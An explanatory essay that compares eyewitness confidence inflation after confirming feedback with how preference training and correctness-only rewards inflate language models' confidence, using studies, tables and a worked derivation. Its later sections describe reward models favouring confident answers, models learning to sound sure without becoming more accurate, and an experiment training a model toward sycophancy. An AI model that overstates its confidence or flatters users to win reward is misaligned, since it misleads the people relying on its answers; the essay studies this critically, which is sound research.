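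But a remark cannot change how sure the witness was before hearing it. Because the experimenters assigned witnesses to groups at random, the groups were about equally sure, on average, when they made their choice. If one group later remembers having been surer, its members are misremembering. A juror who hears that a witness was certain from the start will take this as evidence about the witness's memory, even though part of that certainty came from the police. If the jury also hears the evidence that made the police suspect the defendant, it will count that evidence twice, once directly and once through the witness's confidence.

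Witnesses do not seem to keep their past and present confidence separate. *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) describes an experiment in which Semmler, Brewer and Wells gave witnesses confirming feedback, then asked some how confident they had been and others how confident they were now. The averages were 74.4 and 72.5, less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart. Some witnesses may have overlooked the past tense and answered about the present. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because confirming feedback also changes what witnesses say about how well they saw the culprit and how much attention they paid, and those questions can only refer to the past.

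### How large the effect is

In 2014 Nancy Steblay, Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield Douglass combined the results of 20 published studies with about 7,000 participants. Smalarz (2015), in *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements*, reports that 6% of mistaken witnesses who received no feedback said they had been at least 80% confident, compared with 29% of those who received confirming feedback.

*Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, a set of slides from the National Academies, covers the same meta-analysis. It lists the effect on answers to each question as d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.8 or more usually counts as large.

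| What the witness reports | Effect of confirming feedback (d) |
|---|---|
| Certainty of the identification | 0.98 |
| Willingness to testify | 0.98 |
| Having a good basis for the identification | 0.90 |
| Ease of the identification | 0.86 |
| Quality of the view | 0.58 |
| Attention paid | 0.48 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.98 means that about 84% of the witnesses who received feedback remembered being more certain than the average witness who received none. In an earlier meta-analysis of 20 experimental tests, *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses*, Douglass and Steblay (2006) found smaller effects on questions with a factual answer, such as how long the culprit was in view.

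A rise from 6% to 29% matters a great deal to a court that relies on confident witnesses. In the laboratory, highly confident suspect identifications were right about 97% of the time, or 33.5 times for every mistake. If feedback makes highly confident mistakes nearly five times as common and leaves the number of highly confident correct identifications unchanged, the ratio falls to about seven to one and accuracy to about 87%. This estimate is rough because accurate witnesses also gain some confidence, which would soften the fall, while mistakes at the very top of the scale may multiply by more than five. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, 2% of mistaken witnesses without feedback said they had been at least 90% confident, compared with 23% of those who received confirming feedback.

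The effect extends beyond students in laboratories. Smalarz cites studies that found the effect in children, elderly people and witnesses who rejected the lineup. In *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* (2007), Wright and Skagerberg questioned 134 witnesses to real crimes in the United Kingdom, before and after the witnesses learned whether they had picked the suspect or a filler. The news affected their answers. Researchers can't assign such news at random in real cases, but the study shows that a similar effect occurs in police work.

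### Why mistaken witnesses gain more confidence

In 2002 Bradfield, Wells and Elizabeth Olson tested whether confirming feedback raises every witness's confidence equally. An equal rise would largely preserve the usefulness of confidence for telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. They showed 245 witnesses a lineup with or without the culprit, and gave some of them confirming feedback. Mistaken witnesses gained more confidence than accurate ones, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy was .58 without feedback and .37 with it.

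The correlation between confidence and accuracy is a poor guide to how much to trust any one witness, but it can fairly compare two groups who did the same task. If half the witnesses were right, and confidence followed bell curves of equal width for those who were right and those who were wrong, a correlation of .58 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.84, and one of .37 to about 0.71. Confident and hesitant witnesses would still differ in accuracy after feedback, but by much less.

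Confirming feedback may raise accurate witnesses' confidence less partly because they are already confident and have less room to rise. Whatever the reason, the confidence gap between accurate and mistaken witnesses narrows, which makes confidence a less reliable sign of accuracy.

Laura Smalarz and Gary Wells (2014) then tested whether confirming feedback makes it harder for other people to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Participants watched a simulated crime and made an accurate or mistaken identification, and some received confirming feedback. Each then gave videotaped testimony to an interviewer who didn't know whether the identification was correct or whether the witness had received feedback. A second group of participants watched the tapes and decided whether to believe the witnesses. Without feedback, they believed 70% of the accurate witnesses and 36% of the mistaken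 ones. With feedback, they believed about 63% of both. If equal numbers of witnesses are accurate and mistaken, a believed witness is right about 66% of the time without feedback (70/106) and only half the time with it.

This result is less well established than the effect on the witnesses themselves. Smalarz later tested whether recording witnesses' statements before feedback would protect against its effects, but the feedback did not impair observers' ability to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Smalarz also cites two earlier studies that support part of the 2014 result. In both, observers believed mistaken witnesses more often after confirming feedback, but neither study tested whether observers could still tell the two kinds of witness apart.

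### Why witnesses misremember their own confidence

Wells and Bradfield proposed in 1999 that witnesses form little or no memory of how confident they feel as they choose, or of how good their view was. When someone asks later, witnesses have to work out an answer from what they know by then. A witness who has just heard that the choice was right may reason that the view must have been good.

Steve Charman and colleagues later proposed a version of this explanation based on the strength of a witness's internal cues, such as how well the chosen face matches the remembered one. According to Fukushima's summary in *Does post-identification feedback affect eyewitness' behaviour?* (2024), people rely more on external cues, such as feedback, when their internal cues are weaker. That would explain why confirming feedback raises confidence more in mistaken witnesses than in accurate ones, since an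 innocent person's face usually matches the memory less well than the culprit's does. The explanation doesn't imply that feedback changes the memory of the face itself.

If feedback distorts witnesses' confidence because they have no memory of how confident they were earlier, giving them that memory should protect them. After the identification but before any feedback, Wells and Bradfield asked some witnesses to spend three minutes thinking about how confident they were, how good their view had been and how much attention they had paid. Feedback then had little effect on their answers. The witnesses had not told anyone their thoughts, so they were not simply trying to stay consistent with a public statement.

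A pause might protect witnesses in the same way by giving them time to form their own opinions. Wells and colleagues tested this with 253 students, who watched a one-minute video of a man putting a bomb down an air shaft. The experimenter showed them six photographs that did not include the bomber and pressed anyone who was reluctant to choose. Some students received feedback at once and others 48 hours later, and some answered the questions on the first day and others on the third. The researchers expected late feedback to have less effect, and thought early feedback followed by late questions might have more.

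| When feedback came | When the questions came | Average recalled confidence with confirming feedback | With no feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | At once | 64% | 37% | 27 points |
| At once | After 48 hours | 76% | 44% | 32 points |
| After 48 hours | After 48 hours | 71% | 44% | 27 points |

Delay made no significant difference. The experiment had only a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of delay, so it can't rule one out, but the three gaps are so similar that a large effect looks unlikely. Real witnesses may also wait months rather than two days.

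The result contradicted the researchers' prediction, and they concluded that witnesses form almost no impression of their confidence until someone asks. This fits the findings on private thought, because those witnesses were told to think about their confidence and the students who waited 48 hours were not. The result also rules out one alternative explanation of those findings, that waiting three minutes was enough to weaken the effect. But the researchers adopted this stronger version of their account only after seeing the data.

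Another part of the same experiment offers some support. Students who answered the questions on the first day answered them again two days later, and their two confidence ratings correlated at .85 to .94. They largely kept to their first answers, even those that feedback had already inflated.

The effect of disconfirming feedback is harder to explain. If witnesses have almost no memory of their confidence and use feedback to fill the gap, disconfirming feedback should lower recalled confidence about as much as confirming feedback raises it. In the 1998 experiment it lowered confidence by less, and in the 2003 experiment it had no significant effect. In 2003, students who heard that the suspect was someone else recalled an average confidence of about 44%, compared with about 41% for those given no feedback, so there was plenty of room for a drop. Douglass and Steblay's meta-analysis also found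 smaller effects for disconfirming feedback.

Wells and colleagues suggest that people accept welcome news more readily than unwelcome news. They cite a study of Europeans' reactions to the rise and fall of the euro, in which people mostly believed they had "known it all along" when events turned out as they would have liked. This is a conjecture when applied to witnesses, because the experiment did not measure what the student witnesses wanted to hear. If it is right, weak internal cues explain why feedback can change a witness's account, and the wish to have been right helps to explain why praise changes it more than correction does.

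Witnesses are poor judges of whether feedback has influenced them. In the 2003 experiment, 65% of the students who received confirming feedback denied that it had affected their answer about confidence. Among students who denied any influence, average confidence was 6.7 out of 10 after confirming feedback and 4.1 after disconfirming feedback. Among those who admitted an influence, the averages were 7.6 and 4.7. The gap was about the same in both groups, so a witness's denial is very weak evidence that feedback had no effect.

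It may not help much either if a witness admits that feedback might have influenced them. In the study by Lebensfeld and Smalarz, most witnesses conceded under cross-examination that feedback might have influenced some or all of what they remembered. But the 128 people who judged the testimony were no better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones when they saw the cross-examination.

### Feedback without words

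A police officer can give feedback without meaning to. In *Lineup Administrators' Expectations* (Garrioch and Brimacombe, 2001), 52 participants ran lineups for 52 others who acted as witnesses. The thief was never in the lineup, but the researchers told some administrators that the thief was in a particular position. The administrators had a script and instructions not to depart from it. Even so, witnesses who picked the person their administrator expected were much more confident than witnesses whose administrator had no expectation. Videotapes showed that administrators behaved differently depending on what they expected.

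Charman and Quiroz (2016) found that a smile is one likely signal. In their experiment, administrators who knew which person was the suspect were far more likely to smile when a witness picked that person than administrators who didn't know. Mistaken witnesses who picked the suspect became more confident, while those who picked a filler or rejected the lineup did not.

These witnesses stated their confidence at the end of the lineup procedure, when a court would treat it as their first, uncontaminated statement. Asking for confidence straight away is therefore not enough to keep it uncontaminated if the administrator knows who the suspect is. In a double-blind lineup the administrator does not know, but can still influence a witness by reacting to a choice. *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses' Identification Decisions and Confidence* found that an administrator's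 behaviour could affect witnesses' choices and confidence even when the witnesses had been told that the administrator did not know who the suspect was.

A smile conveys approval, and "Good, you identified the suspect" also tells the witness that they picked the suspect. Information alone can raise a witness's confidence. In an experiment by Luus and Wells (1994), mistaken witnesses became more confident after hearing that another witness had picked the same person. The effect therefore doesn't depend on pleasing the police, although witnesses often get the information through approval from an officer who seems to know the answer.

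### Whether the effect extends to behaviour

Most experiments measure only what witnesses say about themselves. In the 2014 meta-analysis, confirming feedback had as large an effect on witnesses' stated willingness to testify as on how certain they remembered being, but a witness who claims to be willing may not actually testify.

Fukushima, Kayla Jordan and Maryanne Garry tested this in four online experiments with 1,421 participants in total, using the footage from the 1998 study. They asked witnesses for concrete commitments, such as recording a statement for use in court or allowing lawyers to use their identification. Confirming feedback inflated witnesses' accounts of their memory in all four experiments, more than 20 years after the original finding. It also made witnesses more willing to let lawyers use their identification in the second experiment, but it did not consistently make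 them more likely to agree to the requests.

The requests may have been too easy to accept. In the second and third experiments, between 85% and 96% of participants in every group agreed, so feedback could not have raised the rate much. Fukushima also suggests that a serious request might make people examine their own memory more carefully, which would strengthen their internal cues and weaken the effect of feedback, but calls this speculative.

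The fourth experiment avoided that ceiling by asking everyone to write a statement about how they had made their identification. The confirming feedback was that 93% of participants had picked the same person, rather than praise. Participants who received this feedback wrote longer statements than those who received none. Fukushima treats this as preliminary evidence, but a longer account could matter in court even if the witness was no more willing to give one.

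## The case that preference training inflates model confidence in the same way

Confirming feedback makes a witness more confident in a wrong identification as well as a right one. Preference training could do something similar to a language model. If people tend to choose whichever answer sounds more confident, a reward model trained on their choices will score confident answers higher, whether or not those answers are right. The language model can then raise its score by sounding more confident.

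Researchers noticed overconfidence in RLHF-trained models before they had this explanation for it. Kadavath and colleagues reported it in 2022, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 documented the same problem. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recount, pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training worsens their calibration even when accuracy improves. But these early results mostly concerned the probabilities that models assign to their output, which users don't see. They also didn't establish which part of post-training caused the problem, or whether human approval contributed to it.

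### Whether people prefer confident answers

In a typical version of the argument, *The Polite Liar* (2025) claims that raters penalise answers that express uncertainty, and often choose a confident answer with a small error over an accurate but hedged one. The support for this is rather indirect, because the paper cites a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues in which people compared text summaries.

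*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured the effect of hedging more directly. People rated how confident an AI system seemed and how likely it was to be correct. Adding hedges only to wrong statements lowered the correctness ratings of those statements by 17 points out of 100, as a hedge should. In another condition, the hedges followed the system's own uncertainty, so some appeared on correct statements, whose ratings fell from 82 to 59. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that "I am not sure" lowers people's estimates of a model's accuracy.

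If hedges carry some information about accuracy, a rater who can't check the facts will tend to do better by favouring unhedged answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a test of how language models hedge, hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. But when training rewards the wording, a model can learn to drop the hedge without learning the answer. The argument assumes only that raters can't always tell which answer is right, not that they are careless or easily impressed.

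These experiments still differ from preference training, in which people compare two answers and pick one. A rater might mark down a hedged answer judged on its own but choose it over a confident answer that looks suspicious.

### What reward models prefer

Reward models are easier to test than people because researchers can give them the same answer twice with one small change. Leng and colleagues did this with RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They added an instruction asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, then attached random ratings to the answers, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

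When two answers were identical except for the rating, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the one with the higher rating, whether the answer was the better or the worse of the original pair. Leng and colleagues also put a low rating on the better answer and a high rating on the worse one, and the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they had without ratings. Every reward model in the study showed the bias, some much more than others. The bias was weaker when the researchers left out the instruction about ratings.

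It is less clear where this bias comes from. Leng and colleagues point out that the data used to train reward models seldom includes explicit confidence ratings, so the reward models can't simply have copied a human preference for "Confidence: 9". Human approval would be the source only if the reward models learned from people to favour a confident tone and extended this to numbers. They may instead have learned from other text that high ratings go with good work.

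*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested hedges in words, which are closer to what human raters see. A reward model that can tell correct answers from wrong ones should score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer. Every model in the study reversed the last two, scoring the direct wrong answer significantly higher than the hedged one. Adding a hedge to the correct answer also lowered the models' accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6%.

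### What training did to stated confidence

A biased reward model does harm only if the language model learns from the bias. Leng and colleagues trained two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with PPO on 20,480 prompts. In one version, no prompt asked for a confidence rating. In the other, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, and the ordinary reward model scored the rating along with the answer. They then tested the models on six sets of questions, both with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning.

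Their figures for ordinary training are more mixed than their summary, which describes a loss of calibration, with higher ECE and lower AUROC. For Llama3-8B, ECE fell in nine of the 12 comparisons with the starting checkpoint, and AUROC rose in six and fell in six. The results for direct answers on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, show what happened.

| Version of Llama3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy plus ECE |
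|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 92.6% |
| After ordinary preference training | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 | 93.7% |
| After training that also scored stated confidence | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 | 99.7% |

The last column helps separate confidence from accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE gives the average confidence. (If it is underconfident at some levels, the true average is a little lower.) By this estimate, ordinary preference training raised Llama3-8B's confidence in all 12 comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points. ECE usually fell, because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

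Training had a much stronger effect when the reward model could see the confidence ratings. AUROC fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Average confidence on the six direct-answer tests rose from about 94% to 99.7%, which left almost no variation to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model got only about 10% of its direct answers right but rated its confidence in virtually all of them 10 out of 10.

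This is the best evidence in the study that the reward model's bias carries over to the language model. Repeating the same instruction in so many prompts may have taught the language model a stock ending, but that can't be the whole cause. When Leng and colleagues used the same prompts with a reward model they had corrected for the bias, the language model's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.12 instead of 0.22.

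The study also compared models before and after DPO, and these results look better for preference training. For one Llama3-8B model, accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons, ECE fell in ten and AUROC rose in nine. Average confidence still seems to have risen in ten. Preference training therefore tended to make these models more confident, but their answers also improved, so users were not always worse off.

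### How a small bonus for confidence changes a model

A short derivation shows why a reward for confidence should affect right and wrong answers differently. Developers don't usually let a model chase reward without limit. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint, so that the model doesn't drift into strange text that happens to score well. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting checkpoint gives response y, π(y) for the probability after training, and r(y) for the reward. Training tries to maximise the average, over the model's own responses, of

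r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't help, which means that this expression has the same value for every response. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. DPO aims at the same optimum.

Suppose the reward model adds a fixed bonus b to any response that includes "90% sure", whether or not the answer is right. By the formula, the bonus multiplies the odds of that phrase by exp(b/β). In the earlier 100-answer example, the model attached "90% sure" to 80% of its 70 right answers and 30% of its 30 wrong ones. If b/β = 2, the odds are multiplied by e², or about 7.4. The probability of "90% sure" then rises from 80% to 97% for right answers (odds of 4 to 29.6) and from 30% to 76% for wrong ones (odds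 of 0.43 to 3.2).

The model now attaches "90% sure" to about 68 right answers and 23 wrong ones, so 75% of those answers are right, down from 86%. AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.60, and ECE rises from 0.06 to 0.16. The bonus was the same for right and wrong answers, but wrong answers gained the phrase more often because most right answers already had it.

This calculation assumes that the model gives the same answers as before. If the model could give any of several answers to a question, the bonus will also push it towards the ones it tends to state confidently, which are more often right. At the opposite extreme, where all the questions are alike and the model has a 70% chance of answering each one correctly, the same bonus raises its accuracy to 83%.

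| | Before training | Bonus changes only the phrase | Bonus also changes the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 83% |
| "90% sure" among right answers | 80% | 97% | 97% |
| "90% sure" among wrong answers | 30% | 76% | 76% |
| Accuracy at "90% sure" | 86% | 75% | 86% |
| ECE | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Real models presumably fall in between. AUROC drops equally in both cases, but ECE can rise or fall. A fall in ECE after training, like the one Leng and colleagues found on CommonsenseQA, therefore does not prove that the reward model has stopped rewarding confidence. The fall may also have an unrelated cause, since preference training can improve answers in other ways.

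The bonus needn't be large, because its effect depends on its ratio to β. Leng and colleagues started with β = 0.01 for Llama3-8B, so a bonus of 0.02 gives b/β = 2. In the formula for training reward models, scoring the confident version 0.02 higher corresponds to a prediction that people would choose it 50.5% of the time. For Mistral-7B, β was 0.05, so the same ratio would take a bonus of 0.1, or a predicted preference of 52.5%.

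Such figures show how far the optimum lies from the starting checkpoint, but training normally stops well before reaching it, and developers often rescale the scores. The formula correctly implies that the weaker penalty should allow a larger shift. When the reward model could see confidence ratings, Mistral-7B's average confidence on direct answers rose from about 95% to 97%, while Llama3-8B's rose from 94% to 99.7%. However, Mistral-7B also had a different reward model and a learning rate one fifth as high, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

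### Comparison with mistaken witnesses

In the worked example, the bonus distorts confidence about as much as confirming feedback does in witnesses. The correlations found by Bradfield, Wells and Olson imply that feedback lowered AUROC by about 0.13, from 0.84 to 0.71, and the bonus lowers it by 0.15. Among mistaken witnesses, feedback raised the share who recalled being at least 80% confident from 6% to 29%. That multiplies the odds by 6.4, while the bonus multiplies them by 7.4. The close match is a coincidence, since b/β = 2 was only an illustration, but the example shows that a moderate bonus could produce an effect as large as the one in witnesses.

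The reasons for the asymmetry may differ. A fixed bonus raises confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones only when the model is already quite confident. Suppose a model initially said "90% sure" for 20% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones. The same bonus would raise these shares to 65% and 28%. Right answers would gain more, and AUROC would rise from 0.58 to 0.68. A reward for confidence could therefore make an underconfident model more informative. But the models that Leng and colleagues trained already averaged about 94% confidence before preference training.

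Without feedback, mistaken witnesses are seldom very confident, and confirming feedback raises their confidence the most. Their confidence has more room to rise, and they may also rely more on feedback because their memory is weak. A fixed bonus for confidence has no equivalent of this reliance, because it encourages confidence equally whether the model knows the answer or is guessing.

If raters recognised some errors, the bonus for wrong answers would shrink, because a confident error would lose reward whenever a rater caught it. Witnesses get less of this protection, since an officer who believes the suspect is guilty will approve of a mistaken pick as readily as a correct one. For models, the bias should be worst on questions that raters find hard to check.

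### A test that rewarded agreement with wrong answers

Sahoo (2026) tried to produce the effect deliberately in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sahoo put wrong answers in the prompts and trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to agree with them. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with the wrong answer, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. It could also earn up to 0.5 for words that express certainty.

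Sahoo then tested the model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in five subjects, from school physics to moral scenarios. Its ECE was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the untrained model, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.38). A third version, which Sahoo had fine-tuned on correct answers to trivia questions, had an ECE of 0.099, also not significantly different from the tested model's (p = 0.41).

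This is only weak evidence against the claim, even though the reward was much cruder than anything raters would produce and still did little. Training lasted only 750 steps, and in a check beforehand the model had corrected the planted answer in two out of three sampled prompts, so it may not have become very sycophantic. The confidence intervals were wide enough that the experiment could have missed a rise in ECE of 0.02. Most importantly, Sahoo measured the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A to D, whereas the reward was for agreeing and for using certain words. A model could learn to sound sure without any change in those probabilities. The result is therefore better evidence about how far the effects of such training spread than about whether it inflates stated confidence.

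### Comparisons in larger and newer models

The models in these training experiments have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in more than 650 evaluations. They measured confidence by how often a model gave its most common answer across 50 responses. Pretrained models of every size were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many of the finished models were overconfident.

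For most of these models, the researchers could compare only the pretrained and finished versions, so supervised fine-tuning might have caused the change. For one family based on Mistral-7B, they also had the version from after supervised fine-tuning but before DPO. That version and the pretrained one were both better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that preference training was the cause, though only in a single small model. Confidence of this kind can also rise through preference collapse, in which a model's answers become less varied. This can happen without any reward for sounding sure.

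Discrimination can also decline. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B with the chat version, which had been through RLHF, by measuring how much each model's answers varied over 12 samples. This variation separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.875 for the pretrained model and 0.792 for the chat model. On a set of real search queries, the figures were 0.778 and 0.681. Here too, supervised fine-tuning may be partly responsible for the drop.

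Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found the combination of lower ECE and lower AUROC that a bonus for confidence can produce. They applied DPO to Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and tested it on seven tasks. Average accuracy rose from 78% to 81% and ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.117, but AUROC also fell, from 0.806 to 0.785. The change in AUROC varied widely between tasks. It fell from 0.773 to 0.629 on school maths problems but rose by varying amounts on three other tasks. The preferred answers in this training were the correct ones rather than the ones people liked, so a human taste for confidence did not cause the drop in AUROC.

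*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed models from two families through successive stages of training. One was Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released every intermediate version. The number of confident errors grew by a factor of up to 13.7. It grew during DPO, as expected if preference training inflates confidence, but also during verifiable-reward training, which doesn't depend on anyone's approval. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) questions whether the change can be described simply as better or worse. In its tests of reasoning models, different kinds of post-training made confidence informative at different points in the reasoning.

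These comparisons infer confidence from probabilities or repeated samples, so they do not settle what happens to the confidence a model states. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated stated confidence to a small set of components inside models, but it studied only finished models and suggests comparing pretrained, fine-tuned and RLHF versions as a next step.

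Models still word wrong answers too confidently. *Wrong with Confidence*, published in November 2026, found that models hedged only 25% of their wrong answers, compared with 11% of their right ones. Hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. Without the same models' starting checkpoints for comparison, we can't tell from these figures how much of the problem began with preference training.

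## The case that the scoring rule, not human approval, makes models overconfident

*The Alignment Paradox* reported that confident errors increased during verifiable-reward training, which suggests a rival explanation. Perhaps models become overconfident whenever training scores their answers but not their confidence, whether the score comes from a person, a reward model or an answer key. Human approval would then be one such score among several, and the resemblance to a praised eyewitness would be superficial.

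### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, then an answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

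Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions, and a guess at any of the other 40 has a 10% chance of being right. If one model answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. If the other guesses, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong on average, and ranks higher with a score of 64.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. An answer's expected score is then q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if q exceeds t. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so the guesser's score drops to 64 − 108 = −44, while the other model's stays at 60. Few tests work this way. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

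In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how a simple remedy for wrong answers affects accuracy scores. They had four leading models of late 2025 answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice, and withheld the answer if the two attempts disagreed. For GPT-5, the share of wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, but accuracy, the share of right answers, also fell, from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would reject the remedy for all four.

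The same four models also did badly when the prompt stated the scoring rule. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so each would have scored higher by answering nothing. The models were overconfident, but the experiment can't show why. Benchmarks affect a model only indirectly, through developers' choices, and the argument about them concerns whether a model answers at all, not how sure it claims to be. Verifiable-reward training is a more direct test because it builds the benchmarks' scoring rule into training.

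### How a reward for correct answers removes doubt

Pretraining does score probabilities. Its loss for each token is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and a model minimises the average loss by matching the true frequencies. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why pretrained models tend to be well calibrated.

A reward for correct answers has a different optimum. Imagine 100 questions of the same kind. The model's top answer is right for 70 of them and its second choice is right for the other 30, but the model can't distinguish the two groups. If it gives its top answer with probability 0.7 and its second choice otherwise, its probabilities are calibrated, and it gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the questions right. If it always gives its top answer, it gets 70% right. Training therefore pushes the probability of the top answer up to 1,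 although that answer is still right only 70% of the time. The model becomes more accurate but loses its calibration, even though no one has preferred a confident tone.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They argue that such training eventually puts all the probability on a single correct response unless something else in the training rewards variety. That is slightly too strong, since a model that spread its probability over several correct responses would score equally well, although the reward does not favor spreading it.

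Ma and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. During training, the model's average confidence, measured from its output probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A measure of overconfidence that counts only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362, averaged over five sets of competition problems.

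This second figure is hard to interpret. ECE on the same problems fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. The reported overconfidence is larger than ECE, which the paper's formula doesn't allow, so the researchers must have computed it another way, perhaps by averaging over only the overconfident answers. The fall in AUROC from 0.796 to 0.749 is easier to interpret.

The confidence the model stated in words changed in much the same way. ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372, but AUROC also fell, from 0.609 to 0.532, which is close to chance. Adding accuracy to ECE, as for the models Leng and colleagues trained, suggests average stated confidence rose from about 90% to 95%.

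Qwen3-8B was already a finished chat model, so earlier training might have taught it to sound sure. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by starting from the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to make many questions hard to answer. They tested the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, from trivia to graduate-level science.

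| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on the other six | ECE on the other six | AUROC on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correct answers and for calibrated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

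After training on correctness alone, the model was almost 100% sure of everything, up from about 93%. On HotpotQA, expected calibration error (ECE) still fell because accuracy rose more than confidence did. On the other six datasets, accuracy hardly changed, so ECE rose. Leng and colleagues had found the same pattern as on HotpotQA after ordinary preference training, where confidence rose slightly and accuracy rose more. Here it happened with no human judgments in the reward, which is the best evidence that the scoring rule, not human approval, makes models overconfident.

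The first row of the table is a problem for both explanations, though. The pretrained model's stated confidence was already about 93% when it was right only 40% of the time, so most of its overconfidence came before any reward. Pretraining calibrates the probabilities of words, which doesn't guarantee that a stated confidence such as "90% sure" will be accurate.

The scoring-rule account also doesn't fully explain why stated confidence rises. A reward for correct answers is the same whatever confidence the model states, so it doesn't directly favour "100%" over "60%". The stated number may rise because the reasoning before it has become more definite, but this is a conjecture.

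### Scoring confidence as well as answers

If the missing score is the problem, adding it should help. Damani and colleagues tried this, and the bottom row of the table shows their results. Their model stated a confidence p with each answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score for that answer, which is the squared difference between p and the 1 or 0.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, and a little algebra shows why. If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected penalty is

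q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the stated confidence p, so stating anything other than q adds (p − q)² to the expected loss. If q = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 when the model says 70% and 0.30 when it says 100%.

Squaring the difference between p and the outcome matters because the plain difference, though it looks fair, would reward false certainty. A model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.42 on average by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%.

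Subtracting the squared penalty from the expected reward for correctness, q, gives

q − q(1 − q) − (p − q)² = q² − (p − q)².

An honest report therefore scores q², which is larger for answers more likely to be right. The model does best by giving its best answer and stating its true chance of being right.

ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.03, while accuracy dropped by about one percentage point. AUROC rose to 0.69, so the model's confidence began to help separate right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the model was still badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.21, but much better than before training. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make a model overconfident if the feedback is true and applies to the model's confidence as well as its answers.

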